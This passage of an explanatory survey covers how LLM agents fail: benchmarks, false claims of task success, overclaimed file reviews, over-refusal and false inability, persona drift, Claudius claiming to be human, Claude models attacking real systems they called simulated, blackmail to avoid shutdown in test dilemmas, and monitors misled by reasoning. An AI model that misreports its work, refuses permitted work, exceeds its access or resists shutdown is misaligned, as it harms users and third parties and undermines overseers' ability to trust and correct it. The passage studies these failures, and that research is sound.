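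The scoring also left out runs in which a model kept returning empty replies. When Yano and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the airline score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, dropped from 93.3% to 28.7%. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the causes of another model's 85 failures on the Japanese tasks. It attributed 34 of GLM-5.2's failures to the agent, 43 to the simulated customer and 8 to the test. A gap of a few points between two leading models is therefore weak evidence of which is the better agent.

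An agent can also pass a test while breaking a rule. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues which found that between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required check. The scoring is especially uninformative about requests that the policy forbids, because the correct outcome is often an unchanged database. An agent can reach that outcome by explaining the rule or just by failing to find the right tool. *FraudBench* tests such requests directly. A caller tries to get the agent to do something unsafe, and the right response may be to refuse or to involve a person.

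*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) is a similar test of a car's voice assistant, with 58 tools and 19 policy rules, each checked separately. GPT-5 often chose the fastest route without first offering the alternatives that the policy required, and it checked the weather before opening the sunroof in some trials but not in others. It evidently could follow these rules, but it did not do so reliably. About 80% of its persistent failures on ordinary tasks came from acting before it had gathered the necessary information.

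### Missing functions and false reports of success

An agent can also stay on its subject but claim a function it lacks. Asking RoomLine about windows was an earlier example of a request that fits the subject but exceeds the system's functions. Kirmayr and colleagues created 90 tasks with such requests by removing a tool, one of a tool's settings, or a piece of information that a tool would normally return. The agent passes only if it admits that it cannot do what the user asked.

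*TRACE* (2026) describes one of these tasks, in which the agent has to set the fan speed as part of turning on the defroster, but the fan control is missing. The baseline agent skipped that step and reported success. The improved agent left the defroster off and explained why.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in all three trials, from the public leaderboard of CAR-bench.

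| Model | Ordinary tasks | Tasks with something missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% |

Part of the shortfall came from the simulated user, whose mistakes were the only reason GPT-5 did not pass every trial in 8 of the 90 tasks. In about 40% of the GPT-4.1 failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed, the model invented a function or reported an action that had not happened. GPT-5 did this less, but in about 70% of its failures it did not mention a secondary step that it could not carry out, such as a weather check that the policy required.

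Agents also report success on failed tasks when every tool is available. Advani examined 9,876 τ²-Bench conversations with eight models and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of these (36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations), the agent said in its last message that it had completed the task. A typical example is "Your refund has been processed." The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Some of these agents may have truthfully reported an action that a faulty answer key marked wrong, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

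The rate also varied widely by service. False success made up 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail failures, but only 3% of the telecoms ones. Advani suggests that a telecoms customer can check whether the phone now works, while an airline customer has to rely on what the agent says. The test included only one service where customers could check the outcome this way, so other differences between the services could explain the gap.

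False reports are at least as common in longer jobs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of the runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Claude Fable 5 left files unopened in 53 of 100 runs and misled the user in 40 of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 59 and 56. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

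Coding agents make similar claims in real projects. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69.3% of their false statements about their own work overstate what the agent achieved. In one case the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different place from the one its user was working in. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studies failures that users described. In 10.3% of them the agent misreported what it had done, and in 3.1% it misreported its own tools or abilities. Both figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often an ordinary session goes wrong.

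A second language model is not a dependable check on such claims. Advani had five models read the conversations and judge whether the agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.64, because confident closing messages misled the models. A classifier based on word frequencies did much better. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model. But half of those conversations would be false alarms, and the classifier was much weaker when Advani trained it on one service and used it on another. For important actions, comparing the agent's claim with the database is safer.

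### Whether stronger models still need separate checks

Better models make these extra components largely unnecessary for plain out-of-domain requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all since replaced by newer models, refused at least 95% of such requests with written instructions alone. With models of this class, an owner probably gains little accuracy from a separate topic classifier, though it may still save money. In *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025) used a small model to detect breakdowns in conversations and called a larger one only when necessary, which cut the running cost by 54%.

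More reasoning does not always help. When Lei and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in seven Qwen-3 models, five refused fewer plain out-of-domain questions and two refused more. The 32-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 96.5% to 37.9%, while the 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 81.9% to 99.5%. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that strengthening a model's reasoning made it more likely to invent a tool when it had none that fit the request.

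The evidence for separate checks is stronger when a function is missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on CAR-bench's ordinary tasks but no better on the tasks with something missing. *Policy as Code* (2026) uses software instead of the model to check which tools exist while the agent is running. If a tool returns "unknown" for a piece of information, the software stops any operation that would use it and has the agent admit that the information is missing. An agent with this design scored 96.0% to 98.7% on the public missing-function tasks, depending on the measure.

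The software can be simple because it only has to look up which tools are available. The older systems worked in much the same way, since they could not run a command that nobody had written. The lookup doesn't solve everything, though, and the same agent succeeded in only 57 of 90 trials on 30 hidden tasks of all types.

### Refusing too much

Each of these limits can also block legitimate requests. Lei and colleagues tried to make agents stricter by adding a reminder after each user message to go back to the system prompt. With GPT-5, the refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 63.4% to 73.4%, and the agents still accepted 98.2% of in-domain questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, refusals of disguised questions rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but acceptance of in-domain questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. Because the same reminder can affect models so differently, owners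 need to test a limit on legitimate requests with the model they plan to use.

Classifiers involve the same trade-off. Zaera and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one on messages to an online gaming company, about 68% of which were out of scope. The earlier system caught 95.0% of the out-of-scope messages but handled only 41.1% of the in-scope ones correctly. Their system caught 74.8% of the out-of-scope messages and handled 55.7% of the in-scope ones correctly.

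Even a low rate of wrong refusals adds up, because most requests are usually legitimate. Suppose one request in five is out of domain, as on AT&T's early call router. At the rates Lei and colleagues measured for plain questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would wrongly refuse about 42 of every 1,000 requests and answer almost none that it should have declined. Claude Opus 4.1 would wrongly refuse about 2 and answer about 10 that it should have declined.

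A model may also refuse legitimate work that its owner never ruled out. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined three of the five jobs outright, all of which concerned risk or security. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) uses the term "false inability" for an agent's claim that it cannot do something its tools allow. Tests of missing functions cannot detect this error, because an agent that always said "I can't do that" could pass all 90 of Kirmayr and colleagues' missing-function tasks, and only the ordinary tasks would reveal the problem.

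Larson and colleagues prefer a needless refusal to a wrong answer, which is reasonable for a question about opening hours. But a customer with a stolen card loses time if the agent refuses to help, and may lose more if it gives the wrong number. Bohus and Rudnicky found that RoomLine needed different rejection thresholds for different questions. Tech With RJ's agent follows a similar principle, giving off-topic tickets a fixed refusal and sending sensitive ones to a person.

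## When an LLM agent plays a part

An agent can stay on its assigned subject and still be badly wrong about itself. For example, a shop's agent might promise to carry an order to a customer's desk, as if it were a human shopkeeper. This is a role-play failure, in which an agent acts on a false identity or a false picture of its situation, as though it were a character in a story.

### What counts as a role-play failure

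Many companies give their agents a persona, with a name and a tone of voice. This does no harm as long as the agent still acts as the software it is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and then asked for its name. It replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to push it away from its usual character, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. It would be a role-play failure if an agent cited that invented experience as a reason to trust its repair.

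A factual error is a mistake about something other than the agent and its situation. The agent that gives an old phone number to a customer with a stolen card is wrong about the number, but it is still acting as a bank's software dealing with a real customer. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses "role-play" more broadly. If a model trained before the 2022 football World Cup names France as world champions, the paper describes it as playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. In this broader sense, everything a model writes is role-play, so the term can't distinguish one kind of failure from another. Under the narrower definition, the football answer is a factual error.

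Deliberate deception is harder to separate from role-play, because both can produce the same false sentence. Shanahan and colleagues suggest asking the same question several times. A model that is making things up will change its answer each time, while a model with wrong information will repeat the same one. A model playing a deceiver may also repeat itself, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. In their example, an agent is selling a car to two buyers, one who knows the car's mileage and one who knows its age. The agent would lie to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know, and comparing the two conversations would reveal the deception.

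### How a model comes to play a part

A language model calculates P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next piece of text given the text so far. It first learns from writing that includes novels, interviews and film scripts. If the text so far is a conversation with a polite assistant, the most likely continuation is what a polite assistant would write. After the opening of a ghost story, the model may write a ghost's dialogue.

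The owner's instructions therefore work partly as a description of a character. Shanahan and colleagues point out that this description is short and that the conversation keeps adding to it, so the character can change. They say the model never settles on a single character, and they compare this to a game of twenty questions. A model asked to "think of an object" gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever choosing an object, and if the player has it generate the final reply again, it may name a different object.

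That account mostly concerned models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and it left open how much this training changes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that the later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found some support for this in Google's Gemma 2, whose characters differed from one another in nearly the same ways before and after the later training. The Assistant may still be a vague character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites the argument that developers never defined it coherently, leaving the model to fill it in from many conflicting descriptions of how assistants behave.

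### Measuring and preventing drift

Persona drift is a gradual move away from the assigned character. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had three models answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it writes, and averaged them for each character. In all three models, the characters differed most in how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant. The researchers then subtracted the average for the characters from the assistant's average to get a direction, the "Assistant Axis". A model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

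The three models stayed close to the assistant persona in simulated conversations about coding and writing. They moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the persona, so the subject mattered more than how close the model had been before. This is encouraging for an airline's agent, which mostly receives practical requests, although a stranded passenger may also be distressed.

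Those conversations had at most 15 turns, and drift may build up differently over longer ones. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suspected that instructions influence the model less as other text accumulates. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests 23 models on recorded coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps. In sessions this long, software has to summarize the earlier conversation to save space. According to *Measuring What Persists* (2026), summarizing did not reliably undo the drift, but a single exchange that re-established the assistant's role restored its trained manner. A coding agent can change its tone without acting on anything false, so a change of manner is not in itself a role-play failure.

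Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models in character directly, by applying this rule to the activations as a model writes:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer of the network, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. At position 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At position 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2v, which moves the model up to 5.

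The researchers tested the rule on prompts that told a model to play somebody willing to help with harmful requests. The rule cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence and following instructions. But it is imprecise, because a role can be far from the assistant without being harmful. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, but only the demon led to many harmful replies. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't change the model's activations, so it has to rely on instructions and on limits outside the model.

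### The shopkeeper in a blazer

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's chat service.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another supplier. It also claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home in the cartoon. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only after writing notes of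 a meeting with security that never happened. In the notes, security explained that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

Earlier, Claudius had asked customers to pay into an account it had made up. A human shopkeeper could make the same factual error, but the promise to deliver in a blazer makes sense only if the speaker has a body. There is little sign of deception, since Claudius recorded the imaginary meeting in its own notes as well as describing it to staff.

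Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions the blazer as an example of an assistant describing itself as human. The theory explains why this can happen, but not why it happened that night. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but notes that the set-up was misleading in at least one way, because Claudius had been falsely told that it was using email.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop began to make money, and the account mentions no further claim to be human. But Anthropic added no defence aimed at such claims, and it changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period. Nobody can tell which change helped, or whether such a rare episode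 would have recurred without the changes.

Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic stopped this with firmer instructions. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on an agent that was drifting out of its role.

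### Characters that users induce

Users can also persuade an agent to play a part. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in California told its chatbot to agree with everything a customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell a new car for one dollar. The following month, a customer of the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was.

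Only the dealer's chatbot clearly fits the definition. It acted as a salesman who could sell at any price, which was a false picture of its situation, and it made a promise it had no authority to make. The DPD chatbot lost the polite tone its owner wanted, but it could have written its rude poem with an accurate picture of what it was.

Newer models are still vulnerable to this. During the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the manager agent. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then proposed changing this to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it. Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse the appointment. Claudius made an ordinary factual error when it accepted the false vote count,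 but when it treated a vote on a name as the election of a new boss, it also became mistaken about whom it worked for.

A user may cause such a change without intending to. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, Llama 3.3 moved steadily away from the assistant character as it talked with a user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide. The researchers' rule for keeping the model in character reduced the harm in that conversation.

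### Reality taken for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

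The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the fictional target had the same name. Its mistake was about its authority and involved no fiction. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. In the original run, it stopped the attack when it discovered its mistake. That run looks like a clear role-play failure, because the false belief had supported the attack, but in most of Anthropic's reruns the model carried on.

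Claude Mythos 5 is the most difficult case. It released harmful software to the public and used what it obtained to enter a security company's database, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, then tested it. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident, piece by piece, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps.

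The researchers also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. Given these hints when it was about to commit to releasing the software, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted against outside systems about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. If a mistaken belief about its situation had been the main cause of its actions, correcting that belief should have changed them. Telling the model outright that it was on the public internet did stop it from releasing the software by its original route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to release it.

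Anthropic now doubts that the stated belief was entirely genuine, but it found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading. Mythos 5 may have been playing a character in an exercise, finding excuses to continue, or both. So an owner can't assume that an agent's account of its situation explains what it did. That account can also mislead other software. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to treat the events as unreal.

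Reminders helped if they were recent. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the harmful step, it stopped in 40%, and with no reminder it never stopped. Lei and colleagues put their reminders after each user message, but an agent working alone may go for hours without a user message, so software would have to add the reminder just before each risky action.

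### When the confusion was the user's

The older telephone systems could not drift in this way. A recorded question was the same on every call. A system could mistake Boston for Austin, but the mistake affected only one slot of the form, and the system had no description of itself that the conversation could change.

People sometimes treated a program as if it had human understanding. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what users typed and turning their statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Shanahan and colleagues warn of this "Eliza effect" with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user in 2023 that it loved them.

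In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses to make bookings and put "um" and "mm-hmm" into its speech. The people who answered gave no sign of realising that they were talking to a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Disclosure is a sensible remedy when people are confused about what they are talking to, but it doesn't help when an agent is confused about what it is. Claudius wrote to security after its customers, who knew it was a machine, told it so.

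### Whether training can fix it

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They believe that Claude Sonnet 4 treated such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way an AI in fiction would. In support, they found that the model misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character, which the model stopped playing when it took another part.

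They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These worked as well as the best of the earlier training while using about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though they looked much less like the test. Training on them also improved the model's results in a separate audit, which training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

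Training can change the part a model falls into, and teaching a model the reasons for good behavior carries over better than training it on situations like those in the test. But training has not eliminated the problem. Kutasov and colleagues credit these methods, among others, with improvements since Claude Opus 4.5, yet the later Mythos 5 still attacked real systems, and Anthropic's checks before its release gave no warning. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do in a real system.

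Lindsey (2026) is also cautious, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the large differences Kutasov and colleagues found between training methods, but it means that good results on one set of dilemmas don't show that an agent will behave well in a new setting. Failures may also become harder to spot. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

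An owner has to decide what an agent may access before training settles this. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been offline, as intended. That limit would have worked whether or not the models treated their surroundings as real.

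## Confirmation in earlier spoken systems

A spoken dialogue system could complete the wrong task without any component detecting a problem. One caller to AT&T's How May I Help You said, "I wanta find out how much my bill's worth." The system interpreted this as a request for a third-party call, which is billed to another number. It asked which number to bill, asked again when it failed to understand the answer, and then asked which number to call. The caller answered every question, and the system placed the call. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2002) gives this dialogue as an example of a task failure, a call in which the system carries out a task the caller did not want.

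The system asked twice for a phone number but never confirmed the task. Its question about billing gave the caller a clue to the misunderstanding, since it mentioned a call the caller had never asked for. The caller didn't object, perhaps because a question about billing seemed a natural reply to a question about a bill. In another call from the same trial, the system did confirm the task, asking "Do you want to place a call?" before it requested a card number.

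### Explicit, implicit and final confirmation

If a caller tells a Dutch train timetable system, "I want to go to Swalmen," the system can confirm this explicitly ("Do you want to go to Swalmen?") or implicitly ("When do you want to travel to Swalmen?"). In a third kind, final confirmation, the system collects all the details and then checks them together. In Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers, an application reads back a complete coffee order, including the size and the whipped cream, and asks whether it is right.

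After an explicit confirmation, a cautiously designed system waits for a "yes", but after an implicit one, it usually treats the lack of an objection as agreement. RoomLine, the room-booking system, checked the caller's reply for a "no" or a new value. If it found neither, it raised its confidence in the old value to 0.95, even when the value was wrong and the caller had overlooked the error.

Systems also confirmed details without their designers having planned it. In an example from Bohus, RoomLine announced that it had found three rooms on Monday between 2 and 4 p.m., then asked whether the caller wanted a small or a large one. A caller who had asked for Friday could notice the mistake, but the dialogue manager had no record that it had just confirmed the day. AT&T's question about billing worked much the same way.

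### How callers answered a wrong check

*Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) studied how people reply to these checks. Twenty people telephoned two Dutch timetable systems and asked each about three journeys, which produced 120 dialogues. One system used only explicit confirmation and the other mostly implicit. The researchers analysed 443 confirmation questions, each with the caller's reply. 145 of the questions contained an error, either because the recogniser had got the caller's words wrong or because the system had made a wrong assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel today.

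When an explicit check was wrong, 56.6% of the replies contained a "no" and 6.1% a "yes". The rest contained neither. A caller might just give the right station, for example. Bohus later repeated the analysis on RoomLine, with similar results:

| Confirmation | System | "Yes" | "No" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, interpretation right | Dutch timetables | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Explicit, interpretation right | RoomLine | 94% | 0% | 5% |
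| Explicit, interpretation wrong | Dutch timetables | 6% | 57% | 37% |
| Explicit, interpretation wrong | RoomLine | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Implicit, interpretation wrong | Dutch timetables | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| Implicit, interpretation wrong | RoomLine | 6% | 33% | 61% |

A system that waits for a "no" will therefore miss many errors. Treating every reply without a "yes" as a warning works much better. In the Dutch data, this rule caught 94% of the wrong explicit checks (recall), and 88% of its warnings were correct (precision). One table in the paper swaps these two figures, but the counts support the text, because 109 of the 116 wrong checks and 15 of the right ones drew a reply without a "yes".

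The 6.1% probably underestimates how often people approve a mistake. Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 pairs from the analysis, including those in which a user accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. The others were interruptions and questions from the user. They did not report how many pairs there were of each kind. If all 44 had been wrong explicit checks that users accepted, the share would be about 32%. In RoomLine, only 1% of callers said "yes" to a wrong explicit check, but 10% did not correct it. Most of these callers ignored the question and tried to talk about something else.

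Wrong implicit checks confused people more than wrong explicit ones. Replies to wrong implicit checks averaged 7.12 words, compared with 3.21 when the implicit check was right and 3.44 when an explicit check was wrong. About 27% of the replies to wrong implicit checks had an unusual word order, compared with 1% when the check was right, and about one in ten callers said nothing. Some of the extra length is unavoidable, because the caller has to reject part of the question before answering it. There were only 29 wrong implicit checks, so the percentages are rough.

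In the Dutch study, people usually corrected wrong implicit checks. RoomLine's callers were less reliable, failing to immediately correct 118 of 229 wrong implicit checks (51.5%) and 319 of 457 unplanned ones (70%). Bohus found that they were choosing which errors to correct. If RoomLine wrongly recorded that a caller wanted a whiteboard, the caller could ignore the error as long as the room was free at the right time. Callers later corrected 49 of the 118 errors, and 47 of those 49 mattered to the booking. They never corrected another 14 errors that mattered, which contributed directly to failed bookings.

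Selective correction saves the caller effort, but it depends on the caller knowing which errors matter. RoomLine's callers could check the final booking against a written task. A caller who doesn't know how a system will use a detail may leave a serious error uncorrected.

The recogniser that made the original mistake also has to interpret the caller's correction. When RoomLine asked one caller "Did you say 10 a.m.?", the caller replied "yes until noon", and the recogniser produced "guest until one" with a confidence of 0.87. When explicit checks contained a wrong value, 72% of callers said "no" according to the transcripts, but the recogniser's output contained a "no" in only 61% of cases. The Dutch figures for catching errors come from labelled replies, so a running system would probably do worse.

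Implicit confirmation makes this problem harder because callers may respond with a correction when the system is set up to recognize something else. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) describes this in TOOT, an AT&T system for train times. Its designers had written grammars only for the answers they expected. If the system asked for a city and the caller also corrected the time, the reply was outside the grammar.

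To make better use of imperfect replies, Bohus built a model that estimated how likely an interpretation was to be right. It used many features of the question and the reply, not just words such as "yes" and "no". One feature was how plausible the value was in the first place, so a booking at 2 a.m. would need stronger evidence than one at 2 p.m. The model made dialogues with RoomLine more successful and more efficient.

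### Which checks people preferred

*A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling in a speech dialog system* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) compared explicit, implicit and final confirmation in a system called CAMMIA. Users preferred final confirmation, which needs fewer questions, when the dialogue contained no error, and explicit confirmation when an error occurred. A designer can't simply follow this preference, because the system needs the user's confirmation to detect whether it has made an error.

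TOOT's users also valued explicit checks. The researchers had 39 students carry out tasks with different versions of the system, three of which they compared directly:

| Version of TOOT | Turns per task | Corrections per task | Would use it again (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System leads, explicit confirmation | 13.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| User and system share the lead, implicit confirmation | 11.7 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
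| User leads, no confirmation | 16.2 | 7.1 | 1.7 |

The explicit version was slower than the implicit one, but its users had to correct it far less often and liked it more. Leaving out confirmation altogether did not save time. But the comparison can't show how much of this was due to confirmation, because the versions also differed in who led the conversation. When the system led, it asked narrow questions, which reduce recognition errors with or without confirmation.

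Nuance warns that unnecessary confirmations can double the length of an interaction, and recommends confirming related details together. It prefers implicit confirmation when confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm. It recommends an explicit check when confidence is low, when the application is about to do something it can't undo, or when business rules require one, such as before a payment.

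### When a check is worth its cost

A formula can express this advice. Let p be the probability that the system's interpretation is right, L the loss if it acts on a wrong one, c the time and annoyance of asking, and m the probability that the user approves a wrong interpretation.

If the system acts without asking, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks first, it always pays c. It also still acts wrongly whenever the interpretation is wrong and the user approves it, which adds (1 − p)mL. Asking is better when the first total is larger than the second:

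(1 − p)L > c + (1 − p)mL

Moving the last term to the left gives the rule:

(1 − p)(1 − m)L > c

With p = 0.95, m = 0.06 and c = 1, if the loss from a wrong action is 200, the left side is 0.05 × 0.94 × 200 = 9.4, so the system should ask. If the loss is 10, the left side is 0.47, and the system should act without asking. These numbers are illustrative, although 0.06 is close to the share of "yes" replies in the Dutch study.

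One confidence threshold for a whole call works badly because, under this rule, the threshold depends on the loss. The system should ask when it is less than about 99.5% sure if the loss is 200, but only when it is less than about 89% sure if the loss is 10.

It also helps a designer choose between kinds of confirmation. Suppose an implicit check adds no burden but misses half of all errors, roughly as in RoomLine. If an error would cause a loss of 200, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5 with an implicit check and 1.6 with an explicit one, including the burden of asking. If an error would cause a loss of 10, the figures are 0.25 and 1.03. The explicit check is therefore better for a large payment but not for a detail that is easy to change.

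A final confirmation checks several details with one question. If a form has five details and each is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Suppose any error carries a penalty of 10. Checking each detail separately isn't worthwhile, but a single question about all five is, since 0.23 × 0.94 × 10 is about 2.1. This assumes that users check a long list as carefully as a single item, and they may not. In McTear's banking example, the caller approved an amount that was £30 too high.

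The rule leaves out some losses because it assumes that users always approve a right interpretation and that rejecting a wrong one avoids the whole loss. It also treats m as fixed, although people may approve more carelessly if a system asks too often.

Researchers had worked out more general versions of this reasoning. Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, describe a system that selects the action with the highest expected utility. For each action a, such a system calculates

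EU(a) = Σ P(hᵢ) × U(a, hᵢ)

Each hᵢ is a possible state of the world, such as "the user wants a shuttle", and U is how good the action would be in that state. The rule above is the special case with two states (the interpretation is right or wrong) and two actions (ask first or go ahead).

One of their prototypes, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled requests at a front desk on Microsoft's campus. A visitor said, "Hi, I'm here to visit Fred Smith. Can you contact him?" The recogniser garbled the second sentence, but the system still assigned a high probability to the request being a visit. It calculated that acting was better than asking the visitor another question, and offered to call Fred Smith right away. Checking every doubtful word would have wasted the visitor's time, because the garbled words did not affect the task.

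Such a calculation needs a value for each outcome. Paek and Horvitz proposed getting these values from users, either through experiments or by asking them directly. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) instead estimated them from recorded dialogues between 16 people and HIGGINS, a system that guided pedestrians through a simulated city. Skantze rated an outcome as worse the more syllables the user and the system spoke, because the total number of syllables predicted users' satisfaction better than any other measure.

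HIGGINS did not know where the user was, so it had to work out the position from what the user could see. If it wrongly accepted that the user could see a mailbox, it might rule out the true position and have to start again. "Two storey" gave much less information about the position, so a mistake did less damage. A misunderstood destination was by far the most expensive mistake, because the system would guide the user towards the wrong place. Skantze's figures and formulas give these ranges in which asking an explicit question costs the least:

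| What the user seems to have said | Average cost of a misunderstanding | Ask if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 syllables | never |
| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 syllables | 11% to 76% |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 syllables | 47% to 96% |

The system should reject the interpretation below each range and carry on without an explicit question above it. For the building, it should switch from rejecting the interpretation to accepting it at about 71%.

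Skantze's formula accounts for the risk of discarding correct information, which the simple rule omits. HIGGINS sometimes did this because users failed to confirm a third of the correct interpretations it asked about. But the formula assumes that users never approve a wrong interpretation when the system explicitly asks them to confirm it. Assuming instead that they do so 6% of the time hardly changes the result for the ATM, where the upper limit stays at about 96%.

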